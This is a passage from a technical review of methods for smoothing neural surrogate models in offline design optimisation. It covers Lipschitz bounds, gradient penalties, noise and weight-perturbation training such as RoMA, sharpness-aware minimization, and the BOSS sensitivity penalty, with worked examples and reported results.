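Anil and colleagues and Miyato and colleagues disagree about whether equal singular values are desirable. Anil and colleagues prove that a network with slope 1 almost everywhere can have equal singular values without any change to the function it computes. Miyato and colleagues object that orthonormal layers give equal weight to features that training ought to discard. When they widened the last layers of their discriminator, image quality fell with orthonormal layers but not with spectral normalisation. Both groups can be right, because the proof covers only functions with slope 1 almost everywhere. A design objective usually has flat regions and parameters with little effect, so the proof does not establish which method suits a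 surrogate.

### Gradient penalties

Another approach measures the slope itself, at a sample of points, and penalises it. The usual form for discriminators adds

λ × average over sampled points x̂ of (‖∇f̂(x̂)‖ − 1)²

to the loss, where each x̂ lies at a random position on the line between a real image and a generated one. This also penalises slopes below 1. That suits a discriminator whose ideal slope is 1, but a surrogate has no reason to avoid being flat, and a plain penalty on ‖∇f̂(x̂)‖² fits it better. Either way, the penalty acts on the network's real slope rather than on a product of norms, so it does not waste part of the allowance. It costs more to compute, because training has to differentiate the gradient.

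A gradient penalty applies only at the points where it is sampled during training. *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization* (Liu, Williams and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a network trained to represent the outline of a cat when an input t is 0 and a circle when t is 1. Training penalised the network's slope in t at t = 1/3 and t = 2/3. The network became perfectly flat at both points, and nearly all of the change from cat to circle occurred below t = 1/3.

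The same thing can happen to a surrogate that must rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. The smoothest solution has slope 1 throughout. A surrogate that rises from 0 to 1 by x = 0.1 and then stays flat has slope 10 on the way up, but a slope penalty sampled at x = 1/3 and x = 2/3 is zero because the surrogate is flat at both points. Taking more samples helps in one dimension, but no sample can cover a sixty-dimensional space. RoMA avoids part of the problem by penalising the gradient during the search, at the designs the search reaches.

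### A learned bound for each layer

Liu and colleagues' own method limits the slope everywhere without requiring the designer to choose K in advance. Each layer has a trainable number c that sets its maximum stretch. They measure stretch by the largest row sum, which is quicker to compute than the largest singular value:

‖W‖ = max over rows i of Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

If a row's sum exceeds the layer's limit, the network scales the row down. With a limit of 2, the row (2, −1, 1), whose sum is 4, becomes (1, −0.5, 0.5). The training loss then includes the product of all the limits:

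loss = fitting error + α × c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Training lowers the limits until lowering them further would worsen the fit by more than it reduces the penalty. The designer chooses α instead of K, and Liu and colleagues found that one value of α worked for tasks that needed quite different slopes.

This version of the limit compares the change in output with the largest change in any single input. If C is the product of the layer limits, changing all sixty parameters of a robot body by 0.1 can change the prediction by at most 0.1C. If C limited the ordinary slope instead, the prediction could change by up to about 0.77C.

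The method appears to act mainly on steep regions. In networks that reconstruct digits, the average squared gradient over the training data barely changed, from 1.021 without regularization to 1.009 with the learned bound, but the largest squared gradient fell from 23.7 to 9.4. Weight decay, the common practice of penalising large weights, lowered the largest only to 21.2. For a design search, the change in the maximum matters more than the change in the average.

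In one experiment that resembles design optimisation, Liu and colleagues deleted half of the points describing a three-dimensional shape, froze the network and adjusted its input by gradient steps until the predicted surface fitted the remaining points. The average error of the completed shapes fell from 0.0343 to 0.0013 when the network had the learned bound. Unlike an offline design search, however, this search had real measurements to fit at every step.

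### Smooth neural surrogates for legged robots

Moore, Lee and Chen (2026), in *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, found that the learned bound can fail when the permitted slope is small, and changed how the bound divides the slope among the layers. Their networks predict how a four-legged robot will move. A planner searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result, carries out the first part, then plans again. A design search also looks for the best input to a frozen network, so the same flaws in the network can mislead both searches.

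The trouble lies in how Liu and colleagues keep each limit positive. They write it as c = ln(1 + e^θ), a function known as softplus, and train θ. Moore and colleagues calculate how strongly a penalty on the product C then acts on each layer:

∂ log C / ∂θ = (1 − e^(−c)) / c

Suppose each layer's slope limit is c = softplus(θ), where θ is a trained parameter, and the penalty lowers C, the product of these limits. The derivative of log C with respect to θ is 0.1 for a layer with c = 10 and 0.985 for a layer with c = 0.03. The penalty's gradient is therefore about ten times larger for the layer whose limit is already small. That layer can shrink until almost no information passes through it, while the others stay large. Moore and colleagues use c = e^θ instead, which makes the derivative 1 for every layer, so the limits shrink together. They also switch the penalty off once C falls below a chosen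 budget.

They first tested this on interpolation between two shapes, with a tight budget of 8. The softplus network collapsed, even when they made the penalty a hundred times weaker. Across their small test problems, the limit on its input layer fell below 0.03, while the limits on the other layers stayed roughly between 1 and 10. The exponential network met the budget and produced sensible intermediate shapes. These tests used three random seeds. Both networks used Moore and colleagues' penalty, so the softplus network was not exactly Liu and colleagues' method.

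The comparison on the simulated robot used a budget of 10,000 and two sizes of network:

| Network size | Form of the layer limits | Steps to reach the budget | Prediction error | Cost of the robot's movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million weights | exponential | 20,400 | 0.83 | 11.6 |
| 6 million weights | softplus | 49,600 | 0.89 | 14.7 |
| 24 million weights | exponential | 28,200 | 0.87 | 11.8 |
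| 24 million weights | softplus | never | 0.75, then 1.39 after collapse | 89.5 |

The large softplus network effectively had no slope limit for most of its training. It predicted the robot's motion better than the other networks but controlled the robot worst. Its input layer collapsed late in training, and only 14 per cent of trials succeeded at the last checkpoint.

Ordinary networks without a slope limit also predicted more accurately than smooth ones, with a one-step error of 0.476 against 0.571, but they were less useful for control. When the robot had to trot sideways under the gradient-based planner, the ordinary network failed in all five trials and the smooth one succeeded in all five. When its training was stopped early, before it became very steep, the ordinary network managed the trot to the left but was unreliable to the right.

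Moderate budgets gave the best results. Very tight ones slowed learning, and very loose ones made no difference. Yet even a budget of 10,000 is far too loose to serve as a guarantee, since it would let an input change of 0.01 alter the output by 100. The benefit must come from the penalty's effect on the real slopes, which the bound greatly overstates.

How far this carries over to design is uncertain. The robot's planner observes the real state and corrects itself many times a second, which limits the damage from a bad prediction. A laboratory that makes the design with the highest predicted value gets no such correction.

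### A bidding evaluator with a known slope

In most design problems, designers assume a value for the steepness L of the true objective. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (Mou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a rare case in which the designers could derive it. Their system bids for advertising space on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. The design is a plan for spending an advertiser's budget over a day. The surrogate, called the evaluator, predicts the plan's value, and a second network, the planner, learns to produce plans that the evaluator scores highly.

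No advertisement returns more than some maximum value R per unit of money, so two plans whose spending differs by a given amount in one period cannot differ in value by more than R times that amount. Adding this up over T periods gives a Lipschitz constant of at most √T × R. Mou and colleagues train the evaluator to respect the same limit by adding a penalty for each sampled pair of plans p and q:

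max(0, |f̂(p) − f̂(q)| − √T R ‖p − q‖)

Like a gradient penalty, this method acts only on pairs sampled during training. Mou and colleagues later checked 8,000 pairs and reported a Lipschitz constant of 2.2 for the evaluator, against 1.62 for the true value of plans. They consider the constraint met, though the evaluator is about a third steeper than the quantity it predicts. A sample of pairs can also miss places where the evaluator is steeper still.

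The error bound that Mou and colleagues derive has the same form as the distance bound. The slopes sum to 2.2 + 1.62, and the distance is a measure of how far the planner's output lies from past plans. They therefore constrain that distance as well. The planner must imitate past plans closely, and its output may change only gradually as the requested value rises above anything in the data.

Live trials of the system give stronger evidence than a score from a learned oracle. In tests with 6,000 advertisers over 19 days, the value of sales was 3.0 to 3.4 per cent higher than with four existing methods. In a separate eight-day test, the version with the Lipschitz constraint earned 1.8 per cent more than the version without it. But that test appears to have removed the constraint on the planner, not the one on the evaluator, so the trials don't show how much of the gain, if any, came from a smoother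 surrogate.

### Limiting a critic instead of the surrogate

Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, leave the surrogate as steep as training makes it. They put the slope limit on a separate network, the source critic, which learns to give high values to designs from the data and low values to designs that the search proposes. The search then solves

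maximise f̂(x) subject to c(x) ≥ average of c over the data

where c is the critic. A proposed design must look at least as typical of the data as the average past design does.

Without a slope limit, the critic could separate any two sets of designs by an arbitrarily large amount, even if they almost coincided. With the limit, the difference between its average outputs on the two sets is at most proportional to the distance between them. Yao and colleagues impose the limit by weight clipping, which resets any weight outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearest end of the range. For D'Kitty robot designs, which consist of 56 numbers, clipping guarantees a slope of at most about 0.09 everywhere. But the method is crude, and Miyato and colleagues point out that it favours matrices that are sensitive to only a few features, so a clipped critic may fail to detect unusual designs that differ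 from the data in other ways.

In practice the search maximises f̂(x) plus λ times the critic's value, recalculating λ as it proceeds. Yao and colleagues compared 16 methods on eight tasks, five of them from Design-Bench, with ten random seeds and only one proposed design per run. Adding the critic to Bayesian optimization, a search method that fits a statistical model to past scores, improved its average rank from 8.8 to 3.8. Adding it to gradient ascent improved the average rank from 9.0 to 7.4.

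The critic's effect varied widely between tasks, which the ranks don't show. On D'Kitty, the critic raised the score of gradient ascent from 0.57 to 0.89, just above the best visible design at 0.88. It raised the score of Bayesian optimization from 0.61 to 0.71, still below that design. On the eight-letter DNA task, it slightly lowered the score of Bayesian optimization, from 0.586 to 0.570.

The critic helped in a task where the goal was to find molecules that repel water and have few rings. Fewer than 3 per cent of the molecules in the data had two or more rings, and the surrogate's typical error was 25.5 on those molecules, compared with 4.6 over the whole dataset. Plain Bayesian optimization proposed a molecule with two rings, which scored poorly. With the critic, it proposed a long chain with no rings, which scored 22.1, compared with 11.3 for the best molecule in the data. The gain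 came from keeping the search close to the data, which reduces d in the distance bound. The surrogate was no smoother than before, so K did not change.

### Smoothness or different training?

Direct tests of spectral normalization on design surrogates are scarce. Neither Yao and colleagues' 16 methods nor the baselines that come with Design-Bench include a spectrally normalized surrogate. Most of the evidence for hard slope limits in design therefore comes from image generation, shape modeling and robot control.

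Even a successful test would be hard to interpret, because spectral normalization also changes how a network learns. Miyato and colleagues derive the gradient that a normalised layer's raw weights receive:

(1/σ(W)) × (G − λ u vᵀ)

Here G is the gradient with respect to the normalised matrix, u and v describe the direction that the layer stretches most, and λ is a number that depends on the current batch of data (unrelated to the penalty weights above). The subtraction discourages the layer from becoming increasingly sensitive in that direction. Dividing by σ(W) slows learning as the raw weights grow. If σ(W) is 4, the gradient is a quarter as large as at σ(W) = 1. Dividing the weights by 4 also reduces the gradient's effect on the predictions by another factor of 4, so the layer changes a sixteenth as fast at the same learning rate.

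In reinforcement learning, this side effect seems to account for most of the benefit. In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gogianu and colleagues (2021) applied spectral normalization to agents that learn to play Atari games. Normalizing a single layer was enough to make a fairly simple agent perform as well as Rainbow, a much more elaborate one. This does not bound the slope of the whole network, because the other layers are unconstrained. When Gogianu and colleagues left the weights unnormalized and only rescaled the training updates in a similar way, they recovered most of the improvement.

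A design surrogate may behave differently from an agent because it fits a fixed set of scores. An agent's training targets shift as it learns, which makes the size of each update unusually important. To test whether normalisation affects a surrogate through the slope limit or the rescaled updates, an experimenter would need to compare the plain and normalised models with a third that has rescaled updates but no slope limit.

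## How does training with noisy inputs and perturbed weights smooth a model?

A designer can also smooth a surrogate without limiting its layers, by slightly altering its inputs and weights during training. If the surrogate has to predict a design's score correctly even when noise shifts the design, its prediction cannot change quickly around that design. This favours a low slope only where training applies the noise, and unlike spectral normalization, it does not prove a limit on the slope.

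RoMA is the best-known design method of this kind. Yu and colleagues train the surrogate under noise in stage one, then keep adjusting its weights during the search in stage two. Their network is small, with three layers of 64 units, and uses softplus instead of ReLU.

### Stage one: noisy designs and the worst nearby weights

Stage one chooses the weights θ that minimise

max over θ̃ in B(θ) of E[(f̂(x + δ; θ̃) − y)²]

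Here x is a measured design and y its score. The noise δ is a fresh draw for each design from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every coordinate, while y stays the score of the original design. E is the average over designs and noise. θ̃ is an altered copy of the weights, and B(θ) contains every copy that satisfies

‖θ̃_ℓ − θ_ℓ‖ ≤ ε ‖θ_ℓ‖ for each layer ℓ

where the norm is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights. The radius ε is a fraction of the layer's size. At ε = 0.005, a layer with norm 10 can change by at most 0.05. Yu and colleagues use 0.005 on three of their tasks and 0.0005 on the other three, the largest values at which training stayed stable.

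Each training update first searches for the worst θ̃ by taking 20 small gradient steps that raise the loss, pulling the weights back to the edge of B(θ) if they leave it. It then computes the gradient of the loss at θ̃ and applies it to θ. Each design gets its own noise, but the whole batch shares one weight change, so the worst θ̃ is one that worsens many predictions at once.

### What the input noise does

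When the noise is small, f̂(x + δ) is close to f̂(x) + δ·∇f̂(x). Squaring the error and averaging over the noise removes the terms that are linear in δ and leaves

(f̂(x) − y)² + σ² ‖∇f̂(x)‖²

Noise therefore acts like a gradient penalty with weight σ². With σ = 0.1, a slope of 3 at a measured design adds as much to the loss as a prediction error of 0.3. A more careful expansion also contains a term that depends on the surrogate's curvature. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) shows that this term vanishes at the minimum of the loss, to the same order in σ, when the dataset is large.

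For noise of any size, Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, derive the solution that training approaches if the surrogate can be any function at all. Consider a point z. A noisy input that lands on z may have started from any of the measured designs, though more probably from a near one. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is then the average of the designs' scores, weighted by how probably each design was the source:

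m(z) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Statisticians call this the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Because it is a weighted average with positive weights, it can never exceed the best score in the data. In the earlier example, the designs at x = 0, 1 and 2 have scores of 0, 1 and 1.5. With σ = 0.5, m is 1.44 at x = 2 and 1.499 at x = 3, and it approaches 1.5 further out. Gradient ascent on m would still leave the data, because the prediction keeps rising slightly as the two lower-scoring designs lose weight, but the prediction would never exceed 1.5.

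So when a surrogate trained this way does predict an improvement, it is because the network differs from m. It differs because a small network cannot represent m exactly, and because training draws only finitely many noisy inputs, nearly all of them close to the data. In sixty dimensions, noise with σ = 0.1 hardly ever moves a design by more than 1, and the loss barely constrains the network beyond that distance. Both real improvements and false peaks can arise in this region, and input noise does not help distinguish them.

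Nor is m always smooth between designs. For two designs a distance D apart whose scores differ by Δ, its slope at the midpoint is

ΔD / 4σ²

With D = Δ = 1 and σ = 0.1, that comes to 25, whereas a straight line between the two designs has a slope of 1. The noise flattens the surrogate around each design and concentrates the change in the gap between them, much as the gradient penalty did in the example of the cat and the circle. At the midpoint, m is gentler than the straight line only when σ exceeds half the distance between the designs. A small network would probably fit a gentler curve than m here, which is another departure, and a helpful one.

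Koistinen and Holmstrom compared ordinary networks and networks trained with added noise against the limiting solution, a weighted average computed directly. Over 100 repetitions of fitting a sine curve to 40 noisy measurements, the mean squared error was 0.022 for the ordinary network, 0.010 for the one trained with noise and 0.004 for the weighted average. On a classification task with 44 examples, the ordinary network misclassified 28.1 per cent of cases, the network trained with noise 18.9 per cent and the weighted average 20.1 per cent. Noise helped in both experiments, but Koistinen and Holmstrom concede that their settings favoured it in the sine experiment and warn against choosing its size blindly. Their test cases also came from the same distribution as the training data, whereas a design search soon moves outside it.

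### Where the weight perturbation comes from

The inner maximisation over weights comes from work on image classifiers. Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, trains a classifier on the worst small alteration of each image, but it overfits badly. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) describes a classifier that withstood attacks on 84 per cent of its training images but only 43 per cent of new ones. Wu and colleagues noticed that this gap widened as the loss became more sensitive to the weights, so they trained against the worst small weight change as well. This raised the best accuracy under attack from 52.8 to 55.4 per cent, and the accuracy under attack at the end of training, when overfitting is worst, from 44.4 to 54.7 per cent.

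Yu and colleagues kept the weight perturbation but replaced the worst-case input change with Gaussian noise, which made training much more stable. They also kept the relative radius. Wu and colleagues give two reasons for it. Weights differ in size from layer to layer, and a ReLU network computes the same function if one layer's weights are ten times larger and the next layer's ten times smaller, so a fixed radius would treat identical functions differently. (With softplus the second reason holds only approximately.)

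The relative radius also connects weight robustness to the slope. In the earlier linear model, f̂(x; θ) = θ·x, a weight change of fixed size has the same effect however steep the model is, but a limit of ε‖θ‖ allows larger changes in steeper models. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance 1, and the model is the least-squares fit. The worst weight change then adds ε²‖θ‖² to the average loss, the same amount as input noise with σ = ε. At ε = 0.005 this smoothing is negligible. Deep networks can be far more sensitive to weight changes of this size. In Wu and colleagues' classifiers, training against random weight changes required changes about as large as the weights themselves to flatten the loss as much as training against worst-case changes of 0.5 per cent.

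Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, prove a connection for nonlinear networks. The first layer multiplies the design x by a matrix W₁. Let g be the gradient of the prediction with respect to W₁x. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights W₁ has size ‖g‖‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to the design has size at most ‖W₁‖‖g‖. Hence

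‖∇ₓf̂‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖gradient of f̂ in W₁‖

If ‖W₁‖ is 2, ‖x‖ is 8 and the weight gradient has size 4, the surrogate's slope at x is at most 1. When a surrogate fits every score exactly, the average squared weight gradient equals the total curvature of the loss (with squared error scaled by the usual one half), so a flat loss means low slopes at the measured designs. Ma and Ying extend the bound to a neighbourhood of the data, assuming that small changes to the weights do not make the gradients much larger.

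A surrogate trained on noisy inputs will seldom meet the exact-fit condition. Without an exact fit, the average loss can be at its minimum while individual examples still have large gradients that cancel out. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, builds a tiny classifier with three training examples at the same input, two from one class and one from the other. At the best fit, the three gradients sum to zero but none is zero. In this example, a robustness guarantee based on curvature alone understates the effect of a small input change by a factor of more than 210.

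That guarantee came from Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. They conclude more broadly that flatness gives local but not global robustness, and they describe flat regions in which a classifier is confidently wrong. The equivalent in design would be a broad, flat region where the model overestimates the objective. Opazo's counterexample undermines the local guarantee, but it gives no reason to doubt that such regions exist.

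Yu and colleagues support the expectation that flatness in the weights helps away from the data by citing the correlation that Wu and colleagues had seen, along with Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), who in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* found a rank correlation of 0.87 between flatness and robustness across many classifiers. Wu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument based on a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the expected error under random weight noise to the sum of the training error, the rise in training error that the noise causes, and a complexity term. The bound applies to new cases from the same distribution as the training data, and the correlation studies tested classifiers on only slightly altered images, so neither argument covers a design that 300 steps of optimisation have moved outside the data.

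The benefit has limits even for classifiers. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of training methods, the classifier with the flattest loss was one whose training had stopped early, and it was not the most robust. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the gain mainly to less overfitting and finds that large weight changes reduce robustness. If the same holds for surrogates, stage one should mostly improve the fit to a small dataset, and any protection far from the data would be a by-product.

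### Stage two: adjusting the weights during the search

Yu and colleagues give the reach of the noise as their reason for a second stage, since stage one smooths the surrogate only around the training designs. The search starts from the best visible designs. Before each step, stage two picks new weights

θₜ = the θ̃ in B(θ) that minimises ‖∇ₓf̂(xₜ; θ̃)‖ + α (f̂(xₜ; θ̃) − f̂(xₜ; θₜ₋₁))²

Here xₜ is the current design, θ the weights from stage one and θₜ₋₁ the weights from the previous step (θ itself at the start). The first term is the surrogate's slope at the current design. The second is a consistency term, weighted by α, that keeps the prediction there close to its previous value. Yu and colleagues set α to 1. The minimisation takes 100 small gradient steps, after which the design moves one step uphill on the adjusted surrogate. B(θ) is always centred on θ, so the adjustments cannot accumulate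 into a large change.

Stage one made the worst loss in B(θ) as small as it could, so the surrogate fits the data at least that well whichever weights stage two picks there. From many networks that fit the data about equally well, stage two then selects one that is nearly flat at the current design. This can remove a slope that the data do not require. But the guarantee concerns the average error on the training designs, so far from the data, stage two may remove a correct slope as easily as a false one.

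Stage two does nothing at the top of a false peak. The slope there is already zero, and the consistency term is zero if the weights don't change, so the current weights already minimize the objective. The penalty can act only while the search is still climbing. Even then, the consistency term preserves the surrogate's existing errors. If the surrogate predicts 2.5 for a design whose true score is 0.5, the term penalizes moving the prediction away from 2.5.

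### How the adjustment can change the search

When stage two is applied to a linear surrogate, the smallest slope within the radius comes from multiplying every weight by 1 − ε, while a constant term makes up the difference in the prediction. The gradient becomes slightly shorter but keeps its direction, so plain gradient ascent would take slightly shorter steps.

RoMA does not use plain gradient ascent, however. It moves designs with Adam, an optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, developed for training networks. For each coordinate separately, Adam takes a step of

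η × m̂ / √v̂

where η is the step size, m̂ a running average of recent gradients and v̂ a running average of their squares. If every gradient is half as large, m̂ and √v̂ both halve and the step is the same as before. Kingma and Ba list this invariance among the method's advantages. For RoMA it means that a constant reduction in slope, applied from the first step on, has no effect on the path at all. A step is also seldom longer than η in any coordinate. With the value of 0.002 that Yu and colleagues use on the Hopper task, 300 steps can move each coordinate by roughly 0.6, however steep or gentle the surrogate is.

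A gradient reduction that grows during the search does shorten Adam's steps for a while, because with default settings m̂ mostly reflects the last ten gradients and v̂ the last thousand. If a coordinate's gradient is 1 for a hundred steps and then drops to 0.5, its steps are about 60 per cent as long twenty steps later as they were before the drop.

The adjustment can also change the direction of the search, but shrinking some slopes by a constant factor and leaving others alone is not enough. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so that change cancels out too. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) splits each update into a direction, set by the signs of the gradients, and a size, set by their relative variance. For design, this suggests that stage two matters where it reverses the sign of a slope or makes the sign unstable from one step to the next. Suppose the data leave the effect of one limb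 length so uncertain that weights in B(θ) can bring its slope to nearly zero. The slope's sign may then flip back and forth, so that Adam barely changes that limb length, while coordinates whose slopes stay well away from zero under every allowed adjustment keep moving at full speed. This would be a useful way to filter out uncertain changes, but the published experiments record scores and not gradients, so it remains a guess.

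The remaining route is the step size itself, which Yu and colleagues reduce as the predicted score rises:

ηₜ = η₀ (1 − (f̂(xₜ; θₜ) − y₀) / Ns)

Here η₀ is the initial step size, y₀ the starting score, s the standard deviation of the scores in the data and N a constant of about 4 or more. With N = 4, the step size is halved when the prediction is two standard deviations above the starting score and reaches zero at four. Beyond that it becomes negative, so the search reverses direction. This rule directly guards against extreme predictions and would work even on a surrogate with no smoothing.

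Stage two affects the rule only through the prediction, and probably for the worse. On a flatter surrogate, the prediction rises more slowly, so the step size stays large for longer and the design ends up further from the data.

### The Hopper experiments

Yu and colleagues compared three versions of the surrogate on one task, the Hopper robot controller: one trained with Gaussian noise only, one with the weight perturbation added, and the full method. Each addition raised the best score, and they describe the improvement from the weight perturbation as significant. Every version included the Gaussian noise, so the comparison does not measure how much the noise contributes.

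They also ran stage two with each of its terms alone, 16 times per version:

| Stage two objective | Best Hopper score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| both terms | 2,467 | 359 |
| slope only | 2,183 | 330 |
| consistency only | 2,082 | 414 |

In theory, the version with only the consistency term makes no adjustment, because the weights from stage one already reproduce their own prediction and the objective starts at zero. If so, 2,082 is roughly the score without stage two, and the full adjustment adds about 18 per cent, a difference of nearly three standard errors. The slope term alone adds about 5 per cent, which is within the noise. So the slope term, which does the smoothing, has little measurable effect unless the consistency term also keeps the prediction from changing. One possible reason is that the step-size rule depends on the prediction, so an adjustment that lets the prediction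 drift would disturb the rule.

The gain also depends on the choice of α and ε. Across five combinations, the average Hopper score ranged from 2,088 to 2,467, so a poor choice can lower the score as much as dropping the adjustment does. On Ant, the average score ranged only from 462 to 470.

In another test, Yu and colleagues extended the search from 300 to 500 steps, and the best scores stayed stable on all six tasks. This stability is useful in practice because a designer who cannot query the true objective cannot tell when to stop. The scores could be stable because the surrogate remained accurate along the search path, or because the step size shrank as predictions rose and the search almost stopped moving. Running RoMA with a constant step size would distinguish these explanations, but none of the published variants uses one.

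### Discrete designs and latent spaces

Gradient ascent needs designs that can change by small amounts, but the fluorescent protein in Yu and colleagues' benchmark is a chain of 238 amino acids, each one of 20 distinct kinds. They therefore train a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns a design into a list of 32 numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder network turns a latent vector back into a design. The surrogate predicts scores from latent vectors, and both stages of RoMA operate on these vectors. When the search ends, the decoder gives a probability for every amino acid at every position, and the proposed protein uses the most probable one at each position.

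The surrogate is now smooth in the latent vector z, but whether similar proteins get similar predictions also depends on the encoder. Suppose the surrogate's slope in z is at most K. If changing one amino acid moves z by 0.1, the prediction can change by at most 0.1K, but if it moves z by 3, the prediction can change by up to 3K. RoMA does not limit how far apart the encoder places similar proteins. The Gaussian noise in stage one also shifts latent vectors rather than substituting amino acids, so the encoder determines which mutations count as small.

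The decoder causes a different difficulty, because choosing the most probable amino acid makes the proposed protein a step function of z. The protein stays the same until an amino acid's probability moves from, for example, 0.49 to 0.51 and it replaces another. If several positions are close to a tie, a tiny step in z can change all of them at once. The true score therefore jumps, while a smooth surrogate has to predict nearly the same score on both sides of the jump.

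The surrogate's prediction is also for the latent vector z, not for the decoded protein. Re-encoding that protein may give a different latent vector with a different prediction. A designer can measure this discrepancy without a new experiment, and a large one is a reason to distrust the predicted score.

An autoencoder may still help for reasons unrelated to smoothness. It learns to reproduce known designs, so its decoder tends to produce designs that resemble them, at least for latent vectors like those in training. Yu and colleagues credit the mapping to latent vectors for RoMA's good results on discrete tasks. Measuring how much the smoothing added would require comparing those results with a plain gradient search in the same latent space.

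## How do penalties on sensitivity to the weights work, and what do their theorems prove?

RoMA makes a surrogate robust to weight changes by training it at the worst weights nearby. BOSS and IGNITE instead measure how much a small weight change alters the surrogate's average prediction, then penalise or limit that amount during training. IGNITE grew out of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method from image classification that does the same for the training loss.

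### Flattening the loss

A large network has many weight settings with equally low training loss, and some of them predict new cases much better than others. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, look for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. SAM minimises

max over ‖γ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + γ)

plus ordinary weight decay, where L is the training loss, γ a change to the weights and ρ the radius of the neighbourhood. Suppose a model with a single weight has two perfect fits. Near θ = 1 its loss is 100(θ − 1)², and near θ = 3 it is (θ − 3)². With ρ = 0.1, the worst loss in the neighbourhood is 1 around the first fit and 0.01 around the second. Ordinary training has no reason to prefer either, but SAM prefers θ = 3.

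Finding the worst γ exactly would be slow, so SAM replaces the loss by its tangent. On a tangent, the worst change of length ρ points straight up the gradient:

γ̂ = ρ ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖

SAM computes the loss gradient at θ + γ̂ and applies it to θ. Each update needs two gradient computations instead of one, whereas RoMA takes 20 steps to find its worst weights. SAM's update ignores how γ̂ depends on θ. Foret and colleagues were surprised to find that including the missing terms made the results worse. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) proposes a more faithful implementation of the approximation.

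On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, SAM lowered one well-tuned network's test error from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent, even though Foret and colleagues gave ordinary training twice as many passes through the data.

They motivate the method with a theorem. With high probability, the expected loss on new cases is at most the worst training loss within radius ρ plus a term of roughly

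√(p ln(1 + ‖θ‖²/ρ²) / n)

for a network with p weights and n training cases. The theorem assumes that random noise in the weights does not lower the expected loss on new cases. When p is larger than n, the extra term usually exceeds 1, which is no use for an error rate that cannot exceed 1 anyway. Foret and colleagues do not rely on its exact form, which they attribute largely to the details of the proof, and put weight decay in its place.

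### From the loss to the average prediction

BOSS and IGNITE replace the loss by the surrogate's average prediction over the n training designs:

F(θ) = (1/n) Σ f̂(xᵢ; θ)

A search never uses the loss. IGNITE (Dao et al.) also argues that a flat loss may keep single predictions accurate while errors still accumulate over the many steps of a gradient search. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not derive it.

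The two kinds of flatness are closely related when the surrogate fits every score exactly. Suppose a weight change alters the prediction at design i by cᵢ. The squared-error loss then rises from zero to the average of cᵢ², and

(1/n) Σ cᵢ² ≥ ((1/n) Σ cᵢ)²

The right-hand side is the square of the change in F. A surrogate with an exact fit and a flat loss therefore also has a stable average prediction, but a stable average prediction does not guarantee a flat loss. For example, if a weight change raises one of two predictions by 0.3 and lowers the other by 0.3, the loss rises by 0.09 but F does not change.

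### BOSS: the probability of a large change

BOSS adds random noise to the weights and asks how often the average prediction moves by more than a threshold τ. Dao and colleagues define the surrogate's sensitivity as

S = probability that |F(θ + γ) − F(θ)| ≥ τ

where every entry of γ comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They set τ to 0.1.

For small noise, the change in F is close to g·γ, where g is the gradient of F with respect to the weights. If μ is zero, g·γ is normally distributed with standard deviation σ‖g‖. For example, if σ = 0.01 and ‖g‖ = 5, the standard deviation is 0.05, the threshold is two standard deviations from zero, and S is about 4.6 per cent. Halving ‖g‖ puts the threshold at four standard deviations and reduces S to below 0.01 per cent.

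An adversary chooses μ and σ to make S as large as possible. Every surrogate is sensitive to enough noise, so Dao and colleagues keep μ between −0.001 and 0.001 and σ between 0.00001 and 0.01. S depends on a yes-or-no test and provides no gradient to follow, so BOSS draws 100 weight changes, records which of them cross the threshold, and trains a tiny network with two hidden units to predict the answer from γ. The gradient of that network shows which way to move μ and σ.

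The algorithm uses g·γ in place of the true change in F. When μ is zero, a larger σ always makes a large g·γ more likely, so the worst noise is the largest noise allowed, and choosing it doesn't require such an elaborate method.

Training the surrogate needs a quantity that varies smoothly with θ. BOSS uses an upper bound on S:

S⁺ = average over γ of min(1, (|F(θ + γ) − F(θ)| / τ)²)

A change at or above the threshold counts as 1 in both S and S⁺. A change of half the threshold counts as 0.25 in S⁺ and 0 in S. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.05, S is 0.046 and S⁺ is about 0.23.

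Dao and colleagues measured the gap between S and S⁺ during training. It averaged about 0.05 and reached at most 0.075, which they take as evidence that the bound is tight. But under the normal approximation with μ = 0, a gap of 0.05 arises only when S is almost zero or above 0.8. When S is almost zero, S⁺ is also small but still thousands of times larger than S.

That looseness may be useful. When the threshold is many standard deviations away, S is so close to zero that its gradient vanishes, while S⁺ still decreases as g gets shorter. This might explain why a variant called BOSS-2, which computes S directly from the normal distribution, did less well in Dao and colleagues' benchmarks. The bound works less well for very sensitive surrogates. Once a weight change moves F by more than τ, its contribution stays at 1, so the training signal comes entirely from changes that fall short of the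 threshold.

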